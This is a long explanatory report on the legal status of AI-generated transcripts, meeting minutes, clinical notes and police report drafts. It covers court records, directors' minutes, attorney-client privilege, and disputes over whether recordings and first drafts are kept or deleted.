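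In England and Wales, HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, will test AI for producing transcripts in a pilot that the Victims' Commissioner has welcomed. The main aim is to give victims and others better access to court records. A victim who wants to read what the judge said at sentencing can probably tolerate a few wrong words. Software that works well enough for that purpose may still not be accurate enough for an appeal that depends on one of those words.

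### Making the audio the official record

A court could avoid certifying machine text by making the recording the official record and using the text to find passages in it. Holewa said that North Dakota's courts already use the digital audio as the official record when a parent appeals the termination of parental rights, and in other expedited cases. In Florida, by contrast, if a hearing has both a recording and a reporter's transcript, a note to rule 2.535 makes the transcript official "to the exclusion of all electronic records". The note does not change the separate definition used for appeals.

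Audio preserves tone and hesitation, cannot contain a transcription error, and captures both languages when a witness uses an interpreter. Judicial Council staff argue that only a recording can show whether the interpreter translated correctly, since an English transcript contains the interpreter's words, not the witness's. The AI scribes that copied interpreters' mistakes into medical notes had the same limitation.

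The main drawback of relying on audio instead of a written transcript is time. A five-day trial with six hours of testimony a day produces 30 hours of audio, so three appeal judges would need 90 hours between them to hear it once. Lawyers would also have to cite minutes and seconds instead of pages and lines, and deaf participants would still need text.

Software can make a transcript easier to check by linking each word to the moment in the recording when someone said it. An executive named Douglass at For The Record, which sells such a system, told the ABA Journal that linked drafts offer "ultimate transparency". The links are useful when a judge doubts a sentence, because the judge can click on it and listen. They help less when nothing in the sentence looks wrong. If the software drops "not" from a witness's answer, the text will still read smoothly, and a judge who trusts it won't play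 the audio. Making the recording official would settle which version prevails when the two differ, but someone would still have to notice the difference.

Microphones also pick up things that a reporter would leave out, such as a lawyer whispering to a client. Florida therefore requires courts to warn participants about recording equipment and tells lawyers to mute their microphones or step away. NCRA's white paper warns that people with little training can tamper with digital audio almost undetectably. A court can reduce this risk by taking custody of the recording immediately and keeping a protected copy. If the only recording fails, however, there are no reporter's notes to replace it.

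### Correcting a transcript before an appeal

In *United States v. Carter* (1965), a case on correcting certified transcripts, the Second Circuit held that a trial judge may make the record "conform to the truth" during or after the trial. Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure now governs corrections to the record for federal appeals.

Suppose the judge told the jury that it "can't" consider an old conviction, but the transcript has "can". The prosecutor, who needs the verdict to be upheld on appeal, would first check the original notes or recording. Section 753 requires the clerk to let anyone inspect these for free during office hours. A recording is easy to check, but shorthand notes usually need a reporter to read them. If both sides agree on the correct word, they can stipulate to the change. If they disagree, the trial court decides what was said and corrects the record.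 The appeal court can also order a correction itself.

The side asking to change a certified transcript has to overcome the presumption that it is right. If a stenographer made the transcript, she can read back her notes and explain them. If software made it and the transcriber only skimmed the draft, the recording is the only useful evidence. Lawyers who take over a case for the appeal did not attend the trial, so they have no memory to compare with the transcript and may not question a plausible mistake.

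If part of the record is missing, the two sides in California can write an agreed statement of what happened. If they don't, the person appealing can propose a "settled statement", which includes a condensed account of the testimony. The other side can object, and the trial judge resolves any disagreement. The state's Supreme Court has accepted such statements to fill gaps, including more than 100 unrecorded conversations at the judge's bench in one murder case. But Guerrero called the process cumbersome and ruled out using it routinely in place of a verbatim record.

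## Approving the minutes of a board or public body

Unlike court reporters, who usually have no stake in the case, directors approve the record of their own conduct. They were at the meeting, so they can catch mistakes that a transcriber working from a recording would miss. But they may also have to defend their decisions years later with the minutes as their main evidence, so an error in an AI draft can benefit the people checking it.

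### What minutes have to prove

Executives use minutes to carry out the board's decisions, and directors use them to show that they did their duty. *Minutes of directors' meetings* (Hogan-Doran and Gration, 2025), the legal opinion behind the two Australian institutes' joint statement, recommends recording the key points of discussion and, where appropriate, the reasons for a decision. Courts once expected less. In 1991 Justice Young of the Supreme Court of New South Wales wrote that minutes seldom give reasons.

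Young also explained which incidents belong in minutes. The minutes should have recorded that one director knocked another unconscious, but nobody needed to record that entertainers dressed as Santa Claus and elves burst into a conference Young attended. A microphone would pick up both incidents, and software drafting the minutes would have to identify which one to include.

Leaving reasons out of the minutes can hurt directors. In a 2012 case about changes to an investment scheme, an Australian judge found no rationale in the minutes and concluded that the directors had not properly considered their investors' rights. In 2013 another judge doubted directors who testified that they had discussed important matters, because the minutes did not mention any such discussion. But a 2019 judgment held that minutes need not record the arguments for and against a resolution, so the lack of a detailed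 account does not prove that the board failed to discuss something.

Votes need particular care. Some directors in the 2013 case said they had abstained, but the minutes recorded no abstentions. Hogan-Doran and Gration advise directors who dissent or abstain to make sure the minutes show it, and say the minutes should also give the majority's reasons. They also quote a judge's warning about chairs who say "I think we are all agreed on that" instead of taking a vote. An AI tool could easily record that remark as a unanimous resolution, even if a director who stayed silent meant to abstain.

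### The law that makes minutes evidence

The rule that a chair's signature makes minutes evidence is at least as old as the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845*. Section 248 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, in the version current in May 2025, requires every company to record minutes of all proceedings at directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years. If it fails to, every officer in default commits an offense. Under section 249, minutes authenticated by the chair of the meeting or of the next one are evidence of the proceedings. Until someone proves otherwise, the law also treats the meeting as properly held and any appointments made there as valid.

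Australian minutes that meet the one-month and signature requirements are evidence "unless the contrary is proved", under section 251A of the *Corporations Act 2001*. Missing the one-month deadline is an offense even if it was unintentional. Lawyers disagree about how much weight the section gives minutes. Hogan-Doran and Gration think it shifts the burden to the company and its directors to prove the minutes wrong. An analysis on Mondaq, citing a 2013 appeal judgment, argues that the section creates no presumption and that a court must weigh the minutes against the other evidence.

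The James Hardie case shows how hard it can be to dispute approved minutes. The minutes of a February 2001 meeting recorded that the board of James Hardie, a building-products company, had approved an announcement to the stock exchange. The announcement was misleading, and directors later disputed that they had approved it. According to Bright Law's *James Hardie*, the chair signed the minutes in April, but the company had not entered them in the minute book within a month. Australia's High Court still gave them great weight in 2012, because the board had adopted them soon after the meeting and the witnesses were recalling conversations from many years earlier. A director who skims an AI draft and votes to approve it may have the same difficulty disputing a sentence the AI wrote.

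In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, minutes also affect what shareholders can see before they sue. Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect a company's books and records. Amendments that took effect in March 2025 list what those records are. The list includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions, but does not mention recordings or transcripts. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, and an AI transcript would be an obvious candidate. The court can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Proper minutes therefore give a company a better argument for withholding a transcript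 before a lawsuit, though not in discovery once one has begun.

### Two accounts of one discussion

An invented example shows why a more detailed account can be worse. A board is considering whether to buy a delivery company, and the meeting software produces this summary:

> Priya Nair said the price for Harlow Logistics was "insane." Tom Reid, the finance director, said the forecasts were conservative. Ms. Nair asked what would happen if Harlow's biggest customer left. Mr. Reid said nobody had modeled that but it would "probably be fine." The company's lawyer estimated a 40% chance that the customer would end its contract after a sale. After 22 minutes, the board agreed to go ahead with the purchase.

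The company secretary, who was in the room, writes these minutes:

> The board considered management's paper on the purchase of Harlow Logistics. Directors questioned the price and asked how losing Harlow's largest customer would affect it. Management had not modeled this and agreed to do so by June 12. The board received legal advice, which appears in a privileged annex. It resolved to offer up to £18 million, provided the modeling supported that price, because Harlow's depots would spare the company the cost of building its own. Ms. Nair voted against.

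Most of the summary is accurate, but its last sentence describes a conditional offer as an agreed purchase. The summary leaves out the price limit, the reason for the decision and the vote against, which executives need and a court would look for. It includes "insane" and "probably be fine", which a shareholder's lawyer could quote if the purchase went badly. It also discloses the legal advice to anyone who receives the summary. It gives the length of the discussion, 22 minutes, which the Australian Institute of Company Directors and Governance Institute of Australia advise against recording because it does not show how good the discussion was.

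The secretary's version is less quotable, but it does not protect management, because it records that nobody had modeled the loss of the main customer and gives a date for fixing that. Removing this sentence would make the board look better, but it would also make the minutes misleading.

Short minutes can also be inadequate. The two institutes warn that a statement that the board "noted" a key risk is unlikely to persuade a court that directors engaged with it. They suggest words such as "questioned" or "tested their understanding" where accurate. An AI tool asked for brief, neutral minutes could easily write "The board noted the paper."

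### From switching on the tool to adopting the minutes

Boards often use AI without a formal policy, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). In *Governance Insights 2026*, the Canadian law firm Davies recommends that companies ordinarily disable automatic recording and transcription, so that someone has to choose to turn them on. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026), a briefing on UK practice, suggests listing in advance the subjects for which AI use needs extra approval or is banned, such as acquisitions, cyberattacks, whistleblowing and the choice of a new chief executive.

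Participants should also know beforehand what the tool will capture and who will see the output. Hogan-Doran and Gration think a board should use a transcript only if everyone present consents. Clifford Chance distinguishes notice from consent, and points out that telling people about a recording does not establish a lawful basis for it under data protection law. The firm also recommends checking recurring invitations. An outdated invitation let Otter into the Ontario hospital meeting.

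Someone at the meeting needs the authority to switch the AI tool off when the discussion unexpectedly turns to legal advice. Clifford Chance suggests a standing agenda item to remind the board. Philip-Katyal (2026), in *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes*, goes further, recommending that every AI-enabled device in the room be disabled or removed during such discussions. That would also cover directors' own devices, which the company's settings do not control. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) mentions recorders shaped like tie clips and credit cards. The secretary should write down when the tool stopped and restarted, because a draft based on the recording will omit any decision the board made while it was off.

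If nobody stops the tool when someone leaves a meeting, it may send that person a transcript of what was said afterward. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at Marathon Engineering, lost her job during a remote meeting in February 2025. According to Clifford Chance, the note-taking tool Fireflies.ai kept recording after she left the call and later sent her the transcript. In it, a participant hoped that a replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. A board could make the same mistake when it asks its chief executive to leave while it discusses their pay. Turning off automatic sharing would have stopped the tool from sending Waninger the transcript, although she could still have requested it in a lawsuit.

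**Writing the secretary's draft.** The secretary should compare the AI output with their own notes, starting with the exact wording of each resolution, the votes and any conflicts of interest. A director with a personal interest in a decision may have to leave the room, and the minutes should make clear which items that director missed. An audio recording may not show that anyone left. Clifford Chance warns against relying on AI-generated action lists without checking them. It also notes that a draft could prematurely trigger a duty to consult employees if it records a decision to cut jobs when directors are still considering options.

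**Review by the chair.** Many companies send the draft to the chair and chief executive first, and then to the other directors. The chief executive can correct facts, but may also want to soften a passage in which directors challenged management. The chair should watch for this, especially with an AI draft that already leans toward management's papers. Reviewers should also be careful what they write on drafts, since Hogan-Doran and Gration warn that such comments are likely to be discoverable.

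**Correcting and adopting the minutes.** Directors normally consider the minutes near the start of their next meeting. They can correct inaccuracies but should not alter an accurate account of what happened. The minutes of that next meeting should record the changes and, if it isn't obvious, the reason for them. The chair then signs the corrected version, and the company keeps or deletes the recording and drafts according to its retention policy.

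Australia's one-month deadline makes it more important to check AI drafts early. A board that meets every two months has to enter its minutes before directors have approved them. If the secretary files an unchecked AI draft to meet the deadline, the board can still correct it later, but Hogan-Doran and Gration advise keeping the earlier version in some form to show that the company complied. The error would then stay in the company's records with the correction.

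### How the guidance differs

The main governance bodies and law firms accept AI as an aid to drafting minutes, but not as a substitute for the secretary or the board. They disagree more about whether using it is worth the effort. The Australian institutes see more risk for listed and heavily regulated companies than for small companies and charities, and accept that some of these higher-risk companies may prefer not to use AI for minutes at all. Doherty, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *AICD and Governance Institute*, ask whether the controls might take more effort than the tool saves. The question is reasonable for a board that meets six times a year, because the secretary still has to attend, take notes and rewrite the draft.

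In the UK, the Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance* of November 9, 2026, considers which version is authoritative if the recording, transcript and approved minutes differ. Clifford Chance draws on that guidance in its briefing and says that the minutes should be authoritative and that company policy should describe everything else as a temporary aid. Such a policy can settle which version the company treats as official, but a court could still believe the recording.

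*AI in the boardroom* (Featherstone, Haksever and Chang, 2025), an article for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, explains that companies there must keep board minutes for at least seven years, guard against falsification and let directors inspect them in written form. A company with accurate minutes could therefore still break the law if it left them in a vendor's system that directors could not easily search. The article adds that the board, not the vendor, is responsible for an AI tool's errors.

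American law firms focus on the risk from lawsuits. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) warns against "super minutes", AI-written accounts that capture nearly the whole discussion. If a company keeps these as well as its approved minutes, an opponent in a lawsuit can argue that the board left the awkward parts out of the approved version.

| Guidance | View of AI-drafted minutes | Particular concern |
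|---|---|---|
| Australian institutes, May 2025 | Allowed with human review, but some companies may prefer to avoid them | Drafts that favor management's papers over directors' questions |
| Featherstone and colleagues, New Zealand, May 2025 | Allowed with continuous supervision | Whether directors can retrieve and inspect the minutes |
| Goodwin, United States, July 2026 | Allowed with strict controls | Two conflicting accounts of one meeting |
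| Clifford Chance, UK, November 2026 | Allowed as an assistant to the secretary | Settings that save or share output automatically |

### Candor and the case for a fuller record

Lawyers often object that recording a meeting will make directors less frank. In a 2024 poll by the GC100, a group of senior lawyers and company secretaries at large British companies, 36% favored AI in the boardroom, 37% opposed it and the rest were undecided. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents said many directors would be uncomfortable with a recording. Some might speak less, while others might ask questions just to get them on the record.

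Either reaction would make the discussion worse. Directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold to test a proposal, and a transcript would not show that they were doing so. The law firm Skadden adds that transcripts do not capture the tone that marks a remark as a joke. But the poll measured what people expected directors to feel. It did not compare recorded meetings with unrecorded ones, and 92% of respondents had not yet used AI for minutes. Much of the advice also comes from firms that defend companies in court and have good reason to want fewer documents that opponents could use.

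Shareholders and regulators might reasonably want a fuller record, because directors who approve their own minutes can leave out a warning they ignored. In a dispute over what a director knew, the transcript may be closer to the truth than the approved minutes, although Goodwin assumes the minutes are the better account in worrying that the two could conflict. A fuller record can also help careful directors. The Australian institutes point out that a director's own notes may show that they were well informed and asked the right questions. Hogan-Doran and Gration cite a 2011 case in which the judge relied on a company secretary's "comprehensive and detailed" handwritten notes to establish what happened at a meeting.

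Boards can get much of this benefit without a transcript. In the cases that went badly for directors, the minutes lacked reasons, votes or any sign that the board had considered a serious issue, and a secretary could have supplied all of that in a few sentences. A transcript adds the most when directors and the secretary are willing to approve a false account. But a board that intends to falsify its minutes is unlikely to leave the recorder on, so voluntary AI transcription would be a weak safeguard.

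### How a tool can cost a company its privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. Sharing them with an outsider can end that protection. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York considered how the rule applies to a public AI tool, apparently for the first time in the country.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on possible defenses. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' data and disclose it to others. Heppner had also acted without instruction from his lawyers, so the judge found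 that he was not using Claude to get their legal advice.

A footnote in the opinion may matter more to boards than the main ruling. Heppner's lawyers argued that some of what he typed came from their advice. Rakoff wrote that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A director who pastes the company's legal advice into a personal chatbot account creates the same risk. The company could argue that the privilege belongs to it and that one director cannot give it up alone, but a court might not agree. Mallesons' *All above board* recommends prohibiting "open-source" AI platforms for board papers and minutes. It probably means public platforms, since a company can run an open-source model on its own computers without sending the text to anyone.

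Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* reads the Heppner decision narrowly, as a ruling about a consumer product that the defendant used on his own initiative. When a board's lawyer advises directors, by contrast, the conversation is privileged from the start, and the question is whether using a meeting tool makes it less than confidential. Courts had not squarely answered that question as of June 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026).

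Coopers' *Move fast and break evidence* argues that the software is a scribe, not a third party, so privilege should depend on who took part in the conversation. That is persuasive if the vendor only processes the audio for its customer, but less so if it keeps the conversation for its own use, as the plaintiffs allege in the Otter case. The August 2026 ruling that let that case proceed concerned wiretapping and privacy, not privilege. Still, a contract that prohibits the vendor from training on board conversations would make the comparison with a scribe easier to defend.

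Two other federal decisions in 2026, *Warner v. Gilbarco* in Michigan and *Morgan v. V2X* in Colorado, favored AI users but offer boards little help. The courts protected the AI materials of people representing themselves under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Goodwin explains that this protection generally survives disclosure to anyone except an adversary, whereas disclosure to any third party can end attorney-client privilege. Most minutes are not prepared for litigation, so the doctrine may not apply to them.

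A lawyer's involvement may help keep draft minutes privileged. Skadden notes that Delaware law treats drafts written by lawyers as privileged, and Rakoff left open whether Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. It is uncertain whether either point would protect a draft that software produced on a lawyer's instructions. New York City's bar association said in December 2025 that lawyers must obtain a client's consent before an AI system records a call, and should consider whether recording it is wise.

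Even a short summary of legal advice can waive privilege. In a 2006 Australian case that Hogan-Doran and Gration describe, a company gave its opponent a board paper stating that, according to its legal advice, the risk of damages was low. The judge held that revealing this conclusion waived privilege in the entire advice. AI summaries are designed to extract conclusions, so they may include such a statement. A secretary would do better to record only that the board considered legal advice, or to put the details in a separate annex. Labelling the annex "privileged" makes it easier to find and withhold, but Clifford Chance cautions that the label does not create privilege. The business decision that follows the advice is not privileged.

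The prompts directors give chatbots may be just as revealing. Skadden describes a 2026 Delaware case in which a chief executive had asked a chatbot for a strategy to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. The court quoted the exchanges as evidence of motive when it ruled against the executive.

### Councils and other public bodies

A company can keep its minutes confidential, but public bodies usually have to publish theirs. New York's Open Meetings Law requires them to make minutes available within two weeks of a meeting. The minutes must cover at least the motions, proposals, resolutions and votes. A town board that meets monthly will therefore release its minutes before members have approved them. It can mark them as a draft, but residents may act on a mistake before the board corrects it, so the clerk has to check an AI draft before publication.

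In England, the Local Government Act 1972 has a rule for councils similar to the one for companies. The person presiding signs the minutes at the same meeting or the next suitable one, and courts accept the signed minutes as evidence without further proof. The public can generally inspect them for six years.

Public bodies also have less power to make approved minutes the only account of a meeting. Under California's Brown Act, anyone attending an open meeting of a local body may normally record it, and the public may inspect the body's own recording for as long as it exists. The University of Exeter's *Meeting recording guidance* warns staff that recordings, transcripts and chat messages from meetings fall under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, subject to its exemptions. A journalist could therefore obtain a transcript that a committee secretary made only to help draft the minutes.

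The argument about candor is weaker for these open meetings, where members already speak in public. It still applies to closed sessions on subjects such as lawsuits or staff discipline. A clerk therefore needs to stop the tool before the public leaves the room, and should make sure no summary of the closed part appears with the public minutes.

Suppose officials recommend letting a bar stay open until midnight, but councilors approve only 11 p.m. after hearing from its neighbors. An AI tool that relies on the officials' report could write that the council approved the application "as recommended." The bar's owner might then plan for an hour the council had refused. A neighbor who attended the meeting could point out the mistake before the council adopted the minutes, but shareholders would normally have no chance to correct the minutes of a company's board.

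## Keeping or deleting the recording, the transcript and the first draft

After a doctor signs a note or a board approves its minutes, the recording, the raw transcript and the first draft may still exist. They are the best check on the official record, but an opponent can also use them to contradict it.

The court-reporter statute requires the clerk of a federal trial court to keep the original notes or recording for at least ten years. Hospitals usually keep an AI scribe's audio for weeks. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days and that Microsoft stores the files from its scribe, Dragon Copilot, for up to 90 days.

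The recording preserves what people said. The transcript is only the software's interpretation of it, and the first draft shows what the AI wrote before anyone edited it. Someone who has the first draft but not the recording can see which words the signer changed, but can't tell whether the changes were right.

### Deleting everything once the minutes are approved

Lawyers who advise boards generally recommend deleting the recording, transcript and drafts once directors have approved the minutes. The approved minutes are then the company's only account of the meeting, and an opponent can't search a transcript for a careless remark.

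Approval is a sensible time to delete the recording because directors can correct the minutes until then. If the secretary deletes it as soon as the draft is ready, a director who disputes a sentence has nothing to check it against. If it waits for approval, a board that meets every two months would keep each recording for about two months, longer than many hospitals keep theirs.

Deletion also has to be routine. A company that deletes every recording once the minutes are approved can easily explain why one is missing. If a company keeps most recordings but deletes the one in which directors discussed a product that later failed, a judge will want to know why it deleted that one.

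Public bodies have less freedom to delete recordings. California's Brown Act lets a local body erase its recording of an open meeting only after 30 days, even if it approves the minutes sooner.

### Legal holds and other people's copies

A company must suspend its deletion policy once it expects a lawsuit to which the material is relevant. This duty, called a legal hold, can begin before anyone files a case. A lawyer's letter or a serious accident may be enough to trigger it.

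Suppose a board meets in May and discusses dismissing its finance director. On June 3 the director's lawyer threatens to sue, and on June 10 the board approves the May minutes. If the secretary then deletes the recording, as the policy requires, the company has destroyed evidence it had a duty to keep. Automatic deletion is riskier, because the recording disappears unless someone remembers to change a setting.

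Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies when a party fails to take reasonable care of electronic evidence it should have kept, and the evidence is lost and cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable or deciding the case against that party. A judge would probably not find that intent if a secretary forgot about a vendor's 14-day setting, but might if the secretary deleted the May recording after reading the lawyer's letter.

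A legal hold also has to cover the files a vendor stores. Federal discovery rules apply to documents under a party's control, which usually include files its contract lets it retrieve. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* points out that every file from a medical visit, including the system logs, has its own retention and disclosure problems. Deleting the file that a user can see may leave the others on the vendor's servers. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) cites Gerke and Simon's finding that vendors have no common standard for handling this material. A customer therefore has to read its own contract to learn what the vendor keeps.

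Participants may have copies too. Otter emailed its notes on the Ontario liver meeting to 65 people, and the hospital could not have erased those copies by changing its own settings. Incomplete deletion can leave a company worse off than keeping everything. If a former director produces a machine transcript containing a damaging sentence, the company may no longer have the audio that would show the sentence is a transcription error.

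### Treating the audio as working notes

Many hospitals treat a recording as an aid to writing the note, which they discard afterwards. UCSF Health calls it "a temporary aid", deletes it within 30 days and does not give patients a copy. It also generally prohibits patients from recording visits on their own devices. A patient there who questions the note after a month would usually have no recording to check it against.

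Privacy regulators give hospitals good reasons to delete recordings. A recording may contain details of a relative's illness or a remark the doctor would never put in a chart, and hackers can't steal it once it has been deleted. British Columbia's privacy regulator, OIPC BC, tells organizations in *AI scribes and BC privacy law* to delete voice recordings after transcription. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance, NHS Scotland wants software to delete session data automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it.

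Hospitals also have a self-interested reason to delete transcripts. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, reports that most American institutions delete them after the doctor finalizes the note because they see transcripts as a source of risk. Many never receive the audio from the vendor. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* explains that if a patient's lawyer obtains a verbatim transcript that differs from the signed note, the difference becomes evidence against the doctor. The same paper objects that deletion can erase the patient's own account of an illness.

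The cost of storage does very little to explain why organizations delete recordings. One health system in the blog's summary used AI scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year. If each visit lasted 20 minutes and was saved at a quality good enough for speech, the audio would take up about 5 megabytes per visit, or roughly 12 terabytes in all, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Searching the recordings for a lawsuit and protecting them from hackers would cost much more.

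The British Columbia guidance suggests deleting the audio immediately after transcription, but the doctor may not have opened the draft by then. If the software misheard the patient, there would be no recording to check the transcript against. Misrai and colleagues call this a trade-off between privacy and later checks. They propose restricting access to the audio and keeping it until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period so that reviewers can sample it. The hospital would then delete the audio and use transcripts without patients' names to audit care. Their pilot study suggests that such audits are feasible in everyday practice. Doctors may resist the audits if they think managers will use the transcripts to discipline them, so Misrai and colleagues recommend keeping audits separate from discipline.

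### The Washington ruling

Gail Renee Raphael, a Washington State patient, tested the working-notes approach in court in 2026. Her last visit with her primary care doctor took place in March, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* It was a telehealth appointment at The Vancouver Clinic, and the clinic's AI scribe, DAX, recorded it. The American Medical Association reports that Raphael and the doctor discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist. At the end, the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician.

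In *Raphael v. Mantei*, in Clark County Superior Court, Raphael asked for a preliminary injunction (an order a court can make before it decides the whole case) giving her access to the recording. A clinical note might cover the withdrawal in a line or two, whereas the audio would show how the doctor explained it.

Washington's medical-records law gives patients a right to examine and copy their recorded health-care information. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70.02.080*, the provider has 15 working days to respond, and one permitted response is that the information does not exist. The grounds for refusal in *RCW 70.02.090* include that the information "was compiled and is used solely for" administrative purposes, peer review, quality assurance or litigation.

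The clinic argued that the recording served only administrative purposes. The American Medical Association and two Washington State groups representing doctors and hospitals filed a brief supporting the clinic. They compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment and guides the patient's care.

On August 7, 2026, the court agreed with the clinic. It gave "administrative purpose" its ordinary meaning, "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and found that this includes helping doctors with the time-consuming work of writing up a visit. The law therefore did not entitle Raphael to the recording.

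The comparison with handwritten notes is only partly convincing, because a doctor's notes contain what the doctor chose to write down, while a recording contains everything the patient said. The medical groups treated the lack of professional judgment in the audio as a reason to withhold it, but that lack makes the audio valuable to a patient who disputes the doctor's judgment.

The word "solely" could also cause trouble for other clinics. If a doctor replays part of a visit to check a dose before prescribing, the clinic has used the recording to treat the patient as well as to write the note. The association's article quotes the exemption without the word "used", which makes the reason the clinic made the recording seem more important than its later use.

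Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling. The decision also concerned a patient's request for her own records, not discovery in a malpractice case. The association wants recordings protected from discovery too, but an exception to a patient-access law does not by itself protect them. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that someone could request such recordings in a complaint or malpractice case, and that their status relative to the official record is unsettled. The association's account of the ruling mentions no appeal. Law360 suggested in September 2026 that the dispute could signal more litigation.

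Patients who want a recording also have to ask for it quickly. Microsoft keeps recordings from Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX, for at most 90 days. Under that limit, a recording made in March would have expired by the end of June, weeks before the court ruled, unless someone preserved it. Washington gives providers 15 working days, or three weeks, to answer a request, so a clinic that deletes audio after 14 days could lose it before its answer is due. Providers there must keep existing health-care records while a patient's request to see them is pending, according to Health Information & the Law's *Medical Records Collection, Retention, and Access in Washington*. A clinic might argue that this duty doesn't cover working material, but deleting a recording after the patient has asked for it would be hard to defend.

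### Patients' access rights under HIPAA

HIPAA gives patients a separate right to copy their "designated record set", which includes their medical and billing records and any other records a provider uses to make decisions about them. HHS, the federal health department, applied this to recordings in guidance first published in 2002 and last reviewed in January 2023. A provider does not have to record conversations or keep a recording after transcribing it. But if it keeps recordings and uses them to make decisions about a patient, the patient may have a right to them. By contrast, HHS says that a health plan that tapes advice-line calls only to review its customer service does not have to let members hear the tapes.

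Raphael's clinic used its recordings to prepare notes, so it could compare them to those tapes. A patient could reply that later decisions were based on the note, which came directly from the recording. The patient's argument would be stronger if the doctor went back to the audio or transcript while deciding what to do. *All about AI scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, concludes that recordings and transcripts may belong to the designated record set, depending on how and when the provider uses them. It warns that busy doctors may put off finishing a note because they know the transcript is there. If the patient returns before the note is ready and the doctor relies on the transcript, the transcript has become the working medical record.

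McDermott mentions that some hospitals may want to keep recordings of aggressive patients. If a hospital used such a recording to decide whether to stop treating a patient, it would have trouble arguing that it had not used the recording to make a decision about that patient. If a recording counts as part of the medical record, state law may require the hospital to keep it for years.

A provider cannot avoid the access right by leaving the audio with the vendor. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* quotes the government's explanation that a provider must also give access to designated record sets held by its business associates, unless those records duplicate what the provider already has. HIPAA overrides state laws that give patients less access, so an exemption like Washington's would not defeat a valid federal request. But patients cannot sue under HIPAA. They can only complain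 to HHS, and a 30-day deletion schedule may erase the audio before HHS acts.

HHS's test also gives hospitals a bad incentive. The safest way for a hospital to keep recordings from patients is never to consult them, but a doctor who is unsure about a dose should check the recording. UCSF Health tells patients that recordings are not part of the designated record set, but under the federal test, whether that is true depends more on how its clinicians use the recordings than on how the hospital labels them.

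### Why Draft One kept no drafts

Police departments have had the sharpest dispute over first drafts. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write a police report from the camera's audio, but not its video. The software leaves bracketed gaps for details the officer should add. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement that they reviewed it and copies the text into the department's records system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

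In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It quotes an Axon product manager who said in a recorded discussion that the company did not store the original draft "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If the draft was not stored, a defense lawyer could not obtain it.

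Another Axon executive defended the design by comparing Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The comparison works for text the officer wrote, because the officer can testify about what changed and why, but in Draft One the discarded text came from software, which cannot testify. EFF argues that the company's draft and the officer's version are separate records with different authors.

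In one of EFF's examples, a suspect says "yeah" throughout an officer's explanation to show that they are listening. If the report describes this as agreement, a lawyer would want to know whether the officer understood it that way at the scene or the software introduced that interpretation. EFF also worries that an officer whose testimony contradicts their own report could blame the AI for the contradictory sentence, and that a lawyer would struggle to disprove this without the draft. An officer wrongly accused of inventing a sentence also needs the draft to show that the software wrote it.

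Draft One keeps an audit log, but the log records only that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, not what the draft said. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the tool. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon, which sells Draft One, told a Colorado police department that it tracked internally which reports used the tool.

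EFF is not neutral about the product because it opposes all AI-written police reports, but its best evidence is what Axon's own staff said about the design. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, was also worried enough to refuse any police narrative produced with AI help, though it left open accepting them once the products improve.

### California's first-draft rule

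California now requires police to keep the draft that Draft One was designed to discard. The governor signed the law, SB 524, on October 10, 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. The bill's sponsor was an association of public defenders, whose clients stand to gain from seeing how a police report changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) lists associations representing police chiefs and officers among the bill's opponents.

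The committee's analysis cites a healthcare worker's testimony that an AI described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned "pine needles" in the yard. If an officer overlooked a similar inference and signed the report, the first draft would show that the software had introduced it.

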